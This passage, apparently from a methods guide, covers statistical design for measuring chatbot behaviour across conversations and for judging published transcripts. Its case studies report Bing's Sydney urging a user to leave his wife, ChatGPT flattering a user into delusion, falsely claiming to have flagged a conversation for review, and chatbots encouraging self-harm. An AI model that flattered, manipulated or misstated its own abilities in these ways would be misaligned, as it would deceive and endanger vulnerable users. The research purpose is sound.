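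A small pilot can also estimate σ_b² as near or below zero even when histories really do differ, so it is safer to plan for a larger value. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study in which people rate language models, found an intraclass correlation of only 0.011 among ratings by the same person in its pilot, but assumed stronger dependence in sizing the main study.

The pilot should use histories from the population of interest, because r depends on the histories as well as the model. For the same model, a narrower range of histories gives less variance between histories and so a lower r.

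An investigator who wants to know which histories lead to the ban, and not just the average rate, does need repeated replies. The reliability of an average of *n* replies as a measure of one history is

G(n) = r / [r + (1 − r)/n]

When r is 0.4, six replies per history are enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, advises estimating the variances from ten pilot runs and then solving for *n*. In three datasets, the reliability predicted from the first ten runs was within 0.05 of the measured value in 37 of 39 cases.

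### Resampling whole conversations

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a separate estimate of r. The investigator draws H histories at random from the H in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each one. The investigator then computes the average and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Drawing individual replies instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

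*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* applies this method to 202 conversations containing 11,639 pairs of turns. It tested whether features of a turn, such as how far its meaning had moved from the previous turn's, were associated with labels for manipulation. When every turn was treated as independent, 81 associations were significant. After a correction for dependence between turns in the same conversation, 34 of those (42%) were no longer significant.

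Failing the correction shows only that the evidence for a finding is weak, although the paper's title once called such findings possibly spurious. One check selected findings from 152 of the conversations and tested them on the other 50. Of the findings that had passed the correction, 57% held up, compared with 30% of those that had failed. The correction may also be too lenient, since all 202 conversations came from only five users. If each user has distinctive habits, the number of independent units is closer to five than to 202.

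The paper combines the bootstrap with a formula for the effective number of turns, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between successive turns in a conversation. With a ρ of 0.8, 200 turns count as 22. The formula works for the sticky chain but not for Pólya's urn. Once the share in an urn conversation has settled, neighbouring answers are almost uncorrelated, so the formula gives an effective number of nearly a thousand for a thousand answers, when it should be about three. Bootstrapping whole conversations avoids this error.

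The bootstrap should resample histories that are versions of one another as a group. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) has ten language versions of each conversation, so it resamples the original conversations and includes all ten versions of each one drawn.

### Branches that share a beginning

Fifty branches from one saved point are not fifty independent conversations, because they share everything before that point. The later they split, the more they share. If V is again the chance of ending with the recommendation, the correlation between two branches from the same point is

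r = Var(V) / [V̄ × (1 − V̄)]

Here the variance is over all the points the conversation could have reached by that turn, and V̄ is the average of V over those points. The correlation is 0 for branches from the start, if every conversation starts from the same text, and near 1 for branches from just before the end.

In the earlier traffic example, suppose 20% of possible second replies lead to a V of 0.85 and the rest to 0.19. The correlation is then 0.32, and 50 branches taken after one randomly drawn second reply estimate V before that reply about as precisely as three independent continuations started before it. The 50 branches still give a good estimate of V at the point where they split.

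A study might start with R separate conversations, take B branches from each, and draw K replies to the final question at the end of each branch. The variance then has three terms:

Var(mean) = σ₁²/R + σ₂²/(RB) + σ_w²/(RBK)

where σ₁² is the variance between original conversations and σ₂² is the variance between branches of the same one. More branches don't reduce the first term, so a bootstrap should resample the original conversations, each with all its branches. Sharing a beginning is an advantage when the aim is to compare edited and unedited branches, because the shared part cancels out.

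### When no cases appear

If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No cases in 300 conversations are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1%. The chatbot in the example of stratified sampling misbehaved in 0.57% of conversations. A random sample of 300 would miss this behaviour entirely 18% of the time, and it would take about 525 to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

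If a behaviour never appears in K replies to each of H histories, the correct upper limit on its rate lies between 3/(HK) and 3/H. The lower value assumes that every history carries the same risk. The higher one allows for a behaviour that always occurs after some histories and never after others. A sample with no cases is consistent with either assumption, so 3/H is the safe choice. With no cases in 200 replies to 20 histories, the limit is then about 15%, instead of 1.5%.

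Missing results can matter more than the formula. If software errors leave five of 300 conversations unscored and the other 295 contain no cases, all five could have been cases. The rate would then be 1.7%, above the 1% limit.

### How large the variances are in practice

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) measured the variances in whole conversations. A simulated caller had five new conversations with customer service agents about each of 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight. In the four systems they analysed, differences between conversations about the same scenario were nearly always the largest source of variance.

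The scenario mattered most for task completion, where it accounted for 27% to 31% of the variance when the researchers pooled the four systems and 33% to 47% within each system. The within-system range is the relevant one for a claim about a single system, because some scenarios are hard for one system and easy for another. A scenario fixes only the start of a conversation, so replies to identical long histories would probably have a higher r.

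Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that three conversations per scenario are enough for some of their tests, since the 95% interval for task completion is then about 0.034 wide. They obtained this width by repeatedly picking three of the five recorded conversations for each scenario, always with the same scenarios, so it leaves out the variation between scenarios. For generalizing to new scenarios, their variances for one system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, imply an interval about 0.10 wide.

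The shares of variance also depend on what the investigator scores. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated runs accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. A pilot that scores one outcome is therefore a poor guide for planning a study of another.

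### Generalizability studies

Every design so far asks the final question in one way. If the claim is about a model's view and not its answer to one particular sentence, the wording is another source of error. Suppose the investigator asks V wordings of the question after every history, with K replies to each. The variance becomes

Var(mean) = σ_b²/H + σ_v²/V + σ_bv²/(HV) + σ_w²/(HVK)

Here σ_v² is the variance between wordings, and σ_bv² measures how much the effect of wording differs between histories. With a single wording, σ_v² remains in full however many histories the study has.

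Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides methods for estimating such terms. An investigator runs a pilot that varies several conditions together, divides the variance among them, and uses the results to predict the error of other designs before running them.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used the theory to compare ways of asking models what they prefer. The study covered 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations. Eight models faced each outcome in five question formats, with five runs of each:

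- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own choice
- a trade-off between points and a cost described in numbers
- the same kind of trade-off with the cost described in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes

Three models, including Claude, had too many unusable answers for the analysis, so the main results cover the other five. Hung put the scores for each model and format on a common scale, which removes overall differences between models and between formats. The remaining variance divides as follows:

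| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that all models rank higher or lower in every format | 17.9% |
| Formats that change the ranking in the same way for all models | 29.7% |
| A model's own ranking, shared across formats | 2.7% |
| A model's own ranking, specific to one format | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs | 31.1% |

The two rows about a model's own ranking show how models differ, and 87.6% of the variance in those two rows is specific to the format. Some of this could arise by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. In those simulations, the figure averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% only one time in 20. The observed figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one format, any one model, or four outcomes poorly suited to one of the formats.

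More runs would hardly improve the reliability of a model's ranking, which was 0.35 with five formats and five runs. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.38, and unlimited runs to only 0.42, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 formats, assuming that new formats would differ as these five do. Some of the five are near duplicates. Forced choices correlated at 0.99 with self-predictions, but at −0.29 with the trade-offs described in words.

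Reliability varied widely around the average, depending on the outcome. It was 0.89 for keeping or losing human oversight, but the analysis found no stable differences between models for four outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. This doesn't mean that models are indifferent to those outcomes. The formats may also measure different things, since being willing to accept a drawback isn't the same as choosing between two descriptions. All the prompts were single messages, so the study doesn't estimate how much earlier turns matter.

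Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the effect of wording from rerun noise more directly. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt to measure rerun noise, and used 30 system prompts that differed in tone and phrasing to measure the effect of wording. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the standard deviations from reruns and from wording added up to more than the standard deviation between models. In those cases, one answer is weak evidence of how a model differs from the others.

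Adding the standard deviations overstates the combined noise if the two sources are independent, but the study understates rerun noise for some commercial models. It records none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at deterministic settings. Repeating the first prompt would have made that model's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable look stable, but 25 of 29 other prompts led it to a different answer.

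Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety test in which other models judged the replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost.

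Messing also shows that more data can make a narrow design more misleading. In simulations based on votes between pairs of chatbots, 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons per sample, but contained the correct average only 78% of the time with 2,000. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks around the result for that judge and prompt, which may differ from the average over all judges and prompts.

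### What 27 conversations can support

A small study can answer a narrow question well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, tested ways to stop a chatbot from endorsing a user's unsupported beliefs. Nine simulated personas each had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding for the chatbot, one with a safety persona given to the chatbot only at the start, and one with no intervention. Two models scored each whole conversation from −1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more endorsement.

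Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.73. The 27 conversations provide nine independent comparisons, one per persona. The significance test uses all 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or 0.004. The reported value is the next smallest, 4/512, or 0.0078, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

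Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with only nine units. A standard correction would widen this one by about 25%, and it would still exclude zero. The pilot therefore supports the claim that grounding lowered these judges' scores for personas like these.

The experiment can't show whether grounding works better than the safety persona. The difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so either could be somewhat better. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points 80% of the time would take about 75 personas. Each persona had only one conversation per condition, so an unusual result could reflect either the persona or chance. Even if a particular kind of dangerous reply had appeared in none of the nine grounded conversations, the upper limit on its rate would still have been 28%.

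More conversations of the same kind would not fix every weakness. The users were simulated. A classifier could also identify the condition from the chatbot's text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have responded partly to the style an intervention produced.

### What to report

A report should give readers enough information to recalculate the precision of its results:

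- the number of histories, where they came from, and which of them share a user, a scenario or a beginning
- the number of replies to each history, and the number of question wordings and judges
- the model version, date, temperature, system prompt, memory setting and any limit on reply length
- every excluded or unscored conversation, with the reason and how the analysis treated it
- the between-history and within-history variances, and which sources of error the confidence interval covers

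*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, is a good example to follow on the last two points. It explains why 57 of its 3,300 simulated phone calls returned no verdict, and it counts them all as failures. It also states that its error bars cover variation between repeated runs on a fixed set of scenarios, but not uncertainty about the choice of scenarios or the grader.

For the car ban, a result might read: "The model recommended the ban in 55% of 400 replies (95% interval 48% to 62%), with four replies to each of 100 histories. The between-history variance was 0.10 and the within-history variance was 0.15." A reader can work out from these figures that one reply to each of 400 histories would have narrowed the interval to about 50% to 60%.

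## Judging a transcript someone else reports

People who share a striking transcript rarely say how many conversations they chose it from. Readers need that number, or at least an estimate, to judge what the transcript shows.

### How striking transcripts reach readers

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain strange reply in 1% of conversations. The chance of seeing that reply at least once in 200 conversations is

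1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Someone who holds 200 conversations and publishes the strangest will therefore probably have this reply to show. Readers see the same transcript if 200 people each hold one conversation and only those who get the strange reply post it, even though nobody has done anything dishonest.

How much we can infer about the rate from a transcript depends on the number of attempts. If someone promises to publish their first conversation and it contains the reply, a rate below 5% is unlikely, because a chatbot with such a rate would give the reply on the first try less than 5% of the time. If they instead pick the transcript from 200 conversations, the same standard rules out only rates below 0.026%, or about one in 3,900.

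Chat products also let users regenerate a reply, and a published transcript may show only the last attempt. Regenerating at every turn has a large combined effect. If every reply is equally likely to lean toward or against a car ban, ten replies in a row will lean toward it about 0.1% of the time. If the user allows up to three attempts per turn and keeps the first that leans toward the ban, that rises to about 26%, although no single reply is unusual.

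Even a large collection of transcripts can be a biased sample. According to Slashdot, the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations for which users had created public links, and found that users mostly wanted advice and companionship. People may be more or less willing to share a companionship chat than one about a spreadsheet formula.

A reported transcript may leave out text that the model saw, such as the system prompt, stored memory or an earlier request to play a villain. To check whether a strange reply depended on missing text, a reader can send the visible history to the same model 100 times. If the reply comes back 40 times, the missing text isn't needed to explain it. If it never comes back, the missing text may have mattered, the company may have changed the model, or the reply may be rare.

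### Kevin Roose and Bing

On February 14, 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was then open only to testers. His column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), describes the conversation. Bing first declined to reveal its internal code name. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and pressed Bing to describe its own. Bing wrote that it wanted to be free and alive. After about an hour, it said its name was Sydney and it loved him, and it spent much of the next hour urging him to leave his wife.

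The conversation proves that Bing could do this. It also contains a small version of the interruption test described earlier. Roose asked for help buying a rake, and Sydney gave him advice and links, then went back to declaring its love. That is consistent with an attractor, but this was only one run, the interruption was brief, and an hour of romantic talk was still in the history.

We can't tell from Roose's transcript how often Bing behaved this way. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had been testing the chatbot since Microsoft gave journalists access, and that screenshots of other people's odd conversations had prompted him to probe its limits. A week before the column, he had written that Bing was now his favourite search engine, so his earlier chats had evidently gone well.

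Other users met similar behaviour without asking Roose's questions. In an exchange mentioned in the same interview, someone asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and demanded an apology. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had rattled users months earlier, and Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, points to a November 2022 complaint about a misbehaving "Sidney". These reports are also selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such replies occurred.

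Microsoft offered two explanations in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. In a second post with the same heading, it announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if all of those had gone wrong, they would have added only about one percentage point to the overall failure rate, but everyone who talked for that long would have seen a failure.

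The limit was a reasonable precaution, but it couldn't show whether length caused the strange replies, because it also left no time for a dark or romantic theme to build up. Roose noticed that, around the same time, Microsoft had made the chatbot more reluctant to discuss itself, which could also have reduced the strange replies.

A rerun could have separated these explanations. An investigator could have used the February version of Bing to continue Roose's conversation 100 times from just before the declaration of love, then run 100 conversations from equally long histories about lawnmowers and holidays, and 100 new chats that opened with the shadow self. Declarations of love would suggest length as the cause if they followed the lawnmower histories, and the subject if they appeared in the new chats. If they appeared only after Roose's history, the cause would more likely be the particular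 exchange or the combination of length and subject.

Outsiders couldn't run this test once the limit was in place, and they also lacked part of the history. When Bing wrote about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, a safety filter apparently replaced the message with an error notice. Microsoft would have to say whether the model still received the deleted text on the next turn.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

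The second case has a far more complete record. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, its replies convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on a full export of his conversations, which contain more than 5,000 exchanges, with 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT.

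Brooks handed over the whole transcript, so nobody can object that the worst replies were taken out of context. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the same transcript for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT said that it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI and had manually triggered a warning flag. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Together, the transcript and OpenAI's confirmation establish that ChatGPT gave a distressed user false information about its own abilities.

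All this material still comes from one path. Adler also ran automatic classifiers, which OpenAI had developed with MIT, on some of the conversations. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, over 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement". If the sample was random, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, but the estimate covers only those conversations, not other users' chats. We would need the same classifiers' results on ordinary chats to know how unusual 85% is.

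Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Each answer followed a history full of earlier reassurances, so the 50 may provide little more evidence than one independent answer, whereas 50 reassurances in 50 independent conversations would put the rate of reassurance above 94%. Starting a new chat didn't necessarily make the answers independent, because ChatGPT's memory could bring in material from old chats.

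The New York Times reran parts of the conversation by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asking each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the story the excerpt came from. A few recent messages were enough to produce such replies, without the preceding weeks of conversation. But ChatGPT had written the model's side of those excerpts, so the test doesn't show that Claude or Gemini would have built up the same story themselves.

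Brooks had meanwhile described his discoveries to Gemini in a new chat, and Gemini's reply put the chance that they were real at close to zero. The newspaper attributes the difference to the new chat. That is plausible, but Brooks's summary was also worded differently from the excerpts, and he may have used another version of Gemini. Sending the same final question to one version 100 times with the excerpts and 100 times without them would show whether the excerpts change the reply.

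Finding where the conversation turned would take more work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, picked out an early reply in which ChatGPT called one of Brooks's remarks "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". An investigator could branch the conversation just before and just after the flattering reply, continue each branch 100 times with a simulated user, and compare how often ChatGPT gave that reassurance. Brooks's 90,000 words would be good material for building the simulator.

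Only OpenAI could do this faithfully, since doing so would require the same model, system prompt and memory. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company has since improved how the chatbot responds to distress.

### Users who suffered delusions

Adding more users doesn't solve the problem if researchers choose them by how their conversations turned out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Many belonged to a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion and state that the sample isn't representative.

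The logs show that serious failures happened repeatedly. Participants expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10% of them. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

We can't tell from the study how likely such an outcome is, or which features of a chatbot make it more likely. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Suppose 100 of a million users suffer delusions, and 95 of those 100 have seen such claims. Without knowing how many of the other 999,900 users have seen them too, we can't tell whether the claims make delusions more likely.

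| Other users who have seen the claims | Risk among everyone who has seen them | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The claims are a strong warning sign in the first row but uninformative in the second. The 19 logs fit both rows equally well, because they all come from people who were harmed.

Comparisons within the logs avoid part of this difficulty. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so in the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could prolong a conversation or arise because the user is already absorbed in it. Jared Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least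 play a role in" these spirals.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore's group then reran 589 excerpts from 18 of the users on newer and older models, drawing one reply at each point. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose model was known. It showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked excerpts that displayed the behaviour. The rerun also lacked the original system prompts and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o.

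We can't tell from the 36-point gap how much came from the selection and how much from the set-up. Regenerating replies at random points in the GPT-4o conversations, much as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, would remove the selection, and any remaining gap would be due to the set-up.

The rerun does give some evidence about the history's effect. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. But longer histories don't affect every model this way. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the conversation got longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly.

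Rerunning a model cannot show whether the chatbot caused a person's delusions, because nobody can return the real user to an earlier moment. Estimating the risk would require logs from similar users who came to no harm, ideally collected before anyone knew how their conversations would end.

### When one transcript is enough

Each of these cases deserves attention even though it is only one sample. In August 2025, The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would happen about 700 times a week. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss it 99% of the time.

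Users can find failures that a company's tests don't. Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats after "a handful of cases", without waiting for a reliable estimate of how often the failures occurred. *The new Bing and Edge*, its post of February 21, 2023, says internal testing wouldn't typically have found such long sessions.

A single failure also matters more when the user did less to provoke it. Roose set out to test Bing's limits, and a company could reasonably say that few people would do the same. Brooks asked about pi because his son had shown him a video, and he kept asking whether any of it was real. His transcript shows that the failure can happen even to someone who is trying to avoid it.

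Some claims are only about what happened to one person. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him into a religious delusion and toward a suicide attempt. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted after he said he feared he was delusional. If the logs are complete and authentic, they are the right evidence of what ChatGPT told him, and other people's conversations wouldn't improve on them. The logs alone can't establish whether its replies caused the attempt.

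A company that receives such a transcript should still resample the dangerous reply, because a reply that recurs in 30 of 100 samples needs fixing more urgently than one that recurs once. If the reply never recurs in 100 samples, that doesn't refute the report, because the user did receive it and its rate after that history could still be as high as 3%.
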